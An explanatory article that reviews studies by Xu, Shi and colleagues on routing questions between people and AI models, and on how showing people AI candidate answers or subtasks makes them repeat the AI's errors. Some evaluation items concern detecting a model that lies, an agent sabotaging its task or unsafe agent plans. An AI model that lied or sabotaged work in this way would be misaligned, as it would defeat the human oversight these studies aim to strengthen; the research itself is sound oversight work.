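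On 8.9% of the questions, people were right and the AI was wrong, but the rules gained little from this because they kept the AI's answer on at least 93% of the questions. On the deception tasks, where people's errors differed most from the AI's, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. In one set, people caught attempts at social manipulation while the AI caught technical threats.

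### Candidate answers and subtasks

Xu and colleagues then tried to make people more useful on the questions where the AI was least confident. They selected 191 questions and used 122 for testing. In one form of assistance, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own.

| Accuracy of individual answers | Without assistance | With two candidate answers |
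|---|---|---|
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| Questions the AI got right | 44% | 61% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 19% | 25% |

The AI alone scored 37.7%, so the assisted people beat it by less than one question out of 122. About two-thirds of their improvement came from questions the AI had got right, where they could adopt its answer. Their improvement on the questions it had got wrong was so small that it could have been due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first candidate even when the second was correct.

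In the other form of assistance, the model divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answered them. People answered the subtasks where the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model then assembled a final answer. The next table shows the number of correct answers, using the majority answer for each question.

| Type of question | Questions | AI alone | People alone | People with subtasks |
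|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reading passages | 16 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Searchable facts | 20 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Expert exam questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Deception | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 46 | 43 | 36 |

Xu and colleagues describe both forms of assistance as improving accuracy on these questions, but splitting the questions into subtasks lowered the total from 43 to 36. The gain on reading passages is also misleading, because people received only 0.5% of those subtasks and the team scored the same as the model alone. The result for searchable facts is more encouraging, because people handled almost half of the subtasks and the team outperformed both of its members, although 20 questions are too few to be sure.

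The failure on deception, where guessing would have got some of the 17 right, came from the subtasks the model produced. Given a conversation about gardening, it produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so nobody checked for that.

### A large opportunity that routers missed

One explanation for the poor routing results is that people were much weaker than GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues removed that disadvantage. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets, all related to checking AI systems. Three people, whom the researchers call a committee, judged every item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

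The AI models were versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and unassisted committees on 62.5%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of all items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. An oracle selector, which picks the correct answer whenever either side has it, would therefore have scored 78.0%. On test items, people were a more useful second opinion for a model than another AI was, since pairing a model with people gave a higher ceiling (78.1% to 79.1%) than pairing the two models with each other (74.9%).

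Routing captured little of this opportunity. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. For each combination, they selected the routing policy that did best on the test items, which inflates the result. Even so, these policies scored on average 0.3 points below the better member alone. The available confidence scores couldn't identify the items where the human answer was better, so a larger opportunity and a more even match were not enough.

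Shi and colleagues also trained four routers that used the internal workings of a smaller open model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The table gives the best of the four for each dataset. Choosing the best after the test again favours the routers.

| What people and the AI had to judge | AI (Qwen) | People | Best router | Oracle selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies a user preferred | 41.0% | 46.1% | 48.3% | 62.1% |
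| Difficult reasoning and humour | 40.3% | 39.9% | 44.1% | 56.7% |
| Facts about different cultures | 61.5% | 71.2% | 71.4% | 81.4% |
| Searchable facts | 7.9% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Whether a model was lying | 36.9% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| When groups should be treated differently | 48.3% | 37.9% | 48.3% | 65.5% |
| Whether an agent's plan was safe | 76.9% | 84.7% | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| Whether an agent was sabotaging its task | 63.8% | 61.0% | 66.7% | 83.8% |

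People were so much better than Qwen on searchable facts that almost no questions were worth routing to it. On detecting sabotage, people and the AI were about equally accurate. Choosing perfectly between their answers would have added 20 points, but the best router added only 3.

Among the larger models' items, those on detecting deception gave people a relatively large opportunity to correct the AI. On questions of bias and fairness, the AI was often right where people were wrong. These differences come from particular datasets, so they can't establish that people are generally better at spotting deception.

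Strengths found on one set of tasks can be a poor guide to the next. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini written rules, based on what Xu and colleagues had found, for deciding whether a person or an AI should answer. Under these rules, for example, questions involving searchable facts or signs of social manipulation went to people, and specialised science went to the AI. Two versions of this router averaged about 1 point below the AI alone. They scored about 5 points higher on lie detection but 7 points lower on cultural facts. The average fell even though Shi and colleagues had named the relevant human strengths before running the study, as Rastogi and colleagues wanted researchers to do.

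### When help makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues also tested improved versions of the two kinds of assistance. Sonnet gave people up to three candidate answers in random order, without its confidence, so that they wouldn't automatically favour its first choice. For other people, Gemini split the items into subtasks and explained how each one related to the overall question. The whole percentages in the table are calculated from other figures that the paper reports.

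| Human committees | Compared with | All items | Items the AI got wrong | Items the AI got right | Oracle selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% | 78.0% |
| Three candidate answers | Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% | 72% |
| Unassisted | Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% | 76.6% |
| Subtasks | Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% | 71% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the human answers became much more like the AI's. Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. Unassisted committees answered roughly 500 of these correctly, while committees that saw candidate answers got roughly 280 right. The committees that saw candidate answers made up for most of this loss by getting more of the other items right, but Sonnet had already answered those correctly.

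With candidate answers or subtasks, committees became better at recognising safe detailed plans but worse at catching unsafe ones, which matters because safety checks are meant to catch unsafe plans. Unassisted committees were right on unsafe plans 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for committees given candidate answers and 84.9% for those given subtasks.

Hiding the AI's ranking didn't prevent the problem. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on lie detection and 16% on users' preferences, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among three candidates. Something about the wrong answer, perhaps its explanation, must have led both Sonnet and the people to favor it. The subtasks failed for another reason. On cultural facts, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks itself,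 so people mostly reviewed its answers.

This explains how assistance within a case can work against routing between cases. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *q*₀ people's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong and *q*₁ their accuracy on the cases it gets right. The oracle selector's accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)\,q_0$$

The ceiling on what routing can achieve doesn't depend on *q*₁, people's accuracy on the cases the AI gets right, because a perfect router sends those cases to the AI. Any assistance that lowers *q*₀, their accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong, lowers the ceiling, however much it improves their answers elsewhere. In Shi and colleagues' data, candidate answers reduced the maximum gain from routing over the better member from 12.7 points to about 7, and subtasks reduced it from about 13 points to about 7.

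A real router makes mistakes, so *q*₁ has some value. Suppose it sends people a share *s*₀ of the cases the AI gets wrong and a share *s*₁ of those it gets right. If people are as accurate on these cases as on others of the same kind, then

$$\text{gain over the AI} = (1-a)\,s_0\,q_0 - a\,s_1\,(1-q_1)$$

For example, a router might send people half of Sonnet's wrong answers and a fifth of its right ones. With the accuracies in the table, the team would gain 3.3 points over Sonnet if people worked unassisted, but only 1.4 if they saw candidate answers. Showing candidates would help only if the router did worse than random, sending people a larger share of Sonnet's right answers than of its wrong ones.

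Subtasks were less harmful because they improved people's accuracy more on the items Gemini got right. By the same formula, they would help if the router were poor, with *s*₁ more than about 0.7 times *s*₀, and do harm if it were better. A hospital that can't tell which scans its software gets wrong might therefore benefit from assistance at first, but should drop it once its routing improves.

Shi and colleagues checked this interaction directly on 1,936 test items, this time with individual people instead of committees. The router kept the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of the items, so it removed most of the benefit of assistance on items the AI got right. Some of the harm remained on items the AI got wrong, where the combined answers were 7.2 points less accurate with candidate answers than without assistance. With subtasks, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. People with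 subtasks were also more confident, so the router chose their answers more often. Over all items, routing with subtasks was 0.5 points less accurate than routing with unassisted people, which could also be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues' results are less consistent. For the majority answers on their 122 difficult questions, two candidate answers raised the human score from 43 to 47 but lowered the oracle selector's from 65 to 63. For individual answers, the oracle selector's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. One reason may be that unassisted individuals were right on only 19% of the questions the AI got wrong, so they had fewer of these correct answers to lose than Shi and colleagues' committees did.

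### How far to trust the effect of assistance

Shi and colleagues recruited people for the three conditions in separate studies and can't establish that assignment was random. This matters most where few people took part. When the task was to judge the safety of agents' plans, 11 people made all the unassisted judgments, 21 saw candidate answers and 43 worked with subtasks. The fall in accuracy on unsafe plans could partly reflect differences between the people in each group. Because each form of assistance used a different model, the researchers also can't separate the method's effect from the model's.

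The assistants could not search the web, but the versions of the models that Shi and colleagues scored could do so on the two factual datasets. The advice was therefore probably worse than the AI answers in the comparison. Candidate answers lowered people's accuracy on searchable facts by 26.3 points. Without that dataset, they would have raised overall human accuracy by about 1 point instead of lowering it by 0.8. So the study is weak evidence about the average effect of good candidate answers. It is stronger evidence that people tend to repeat the AI's errors, since this tendency was large with both methods and the evidence on ignored alternatives also supports it.

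The choice of tasks also affects how much people can improve on the AI. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a test model scored below 70%. They rejected several because models already scored about 95%, which would have left people far fewer errors to correct. Both studies recruited non-specialists online. Specialists might correct more of the AI's mistakes and be harder to mislead.

Small errors in handling data can produce effects as large as the ones being studied. Shi and colleagues at first compared votes from about seven unassisted answers per question on searchable facts with votes from only three assisted ones. Larger groups vote more accurately, so assistance seemed harmful. On cultural facts, their software had discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of how people typed them, which made subtasks look better than they were. They corrected both problems before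 publication.

### Assistance that keeps people's judgment independent

The harm comes from showing people the AI's conclusions before they have reached their own, so one remedy is to withhold those conclusions. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence it had found but not its verdict. They could save time finding sources and still judge what they proved. The evidence could still mislead them if the AI had searched for the wrong thing.

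Another option is to ask for people's answers before showing them any advice. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this, especially on cases where the AI is confident but wrong, because a router that relies on the AI's confidence will rarely send those cases to a person. For example, a radiologist could record a diagnosis before opening the software's report and still change it afterwards, while the hospital keeps the original for its router to use.
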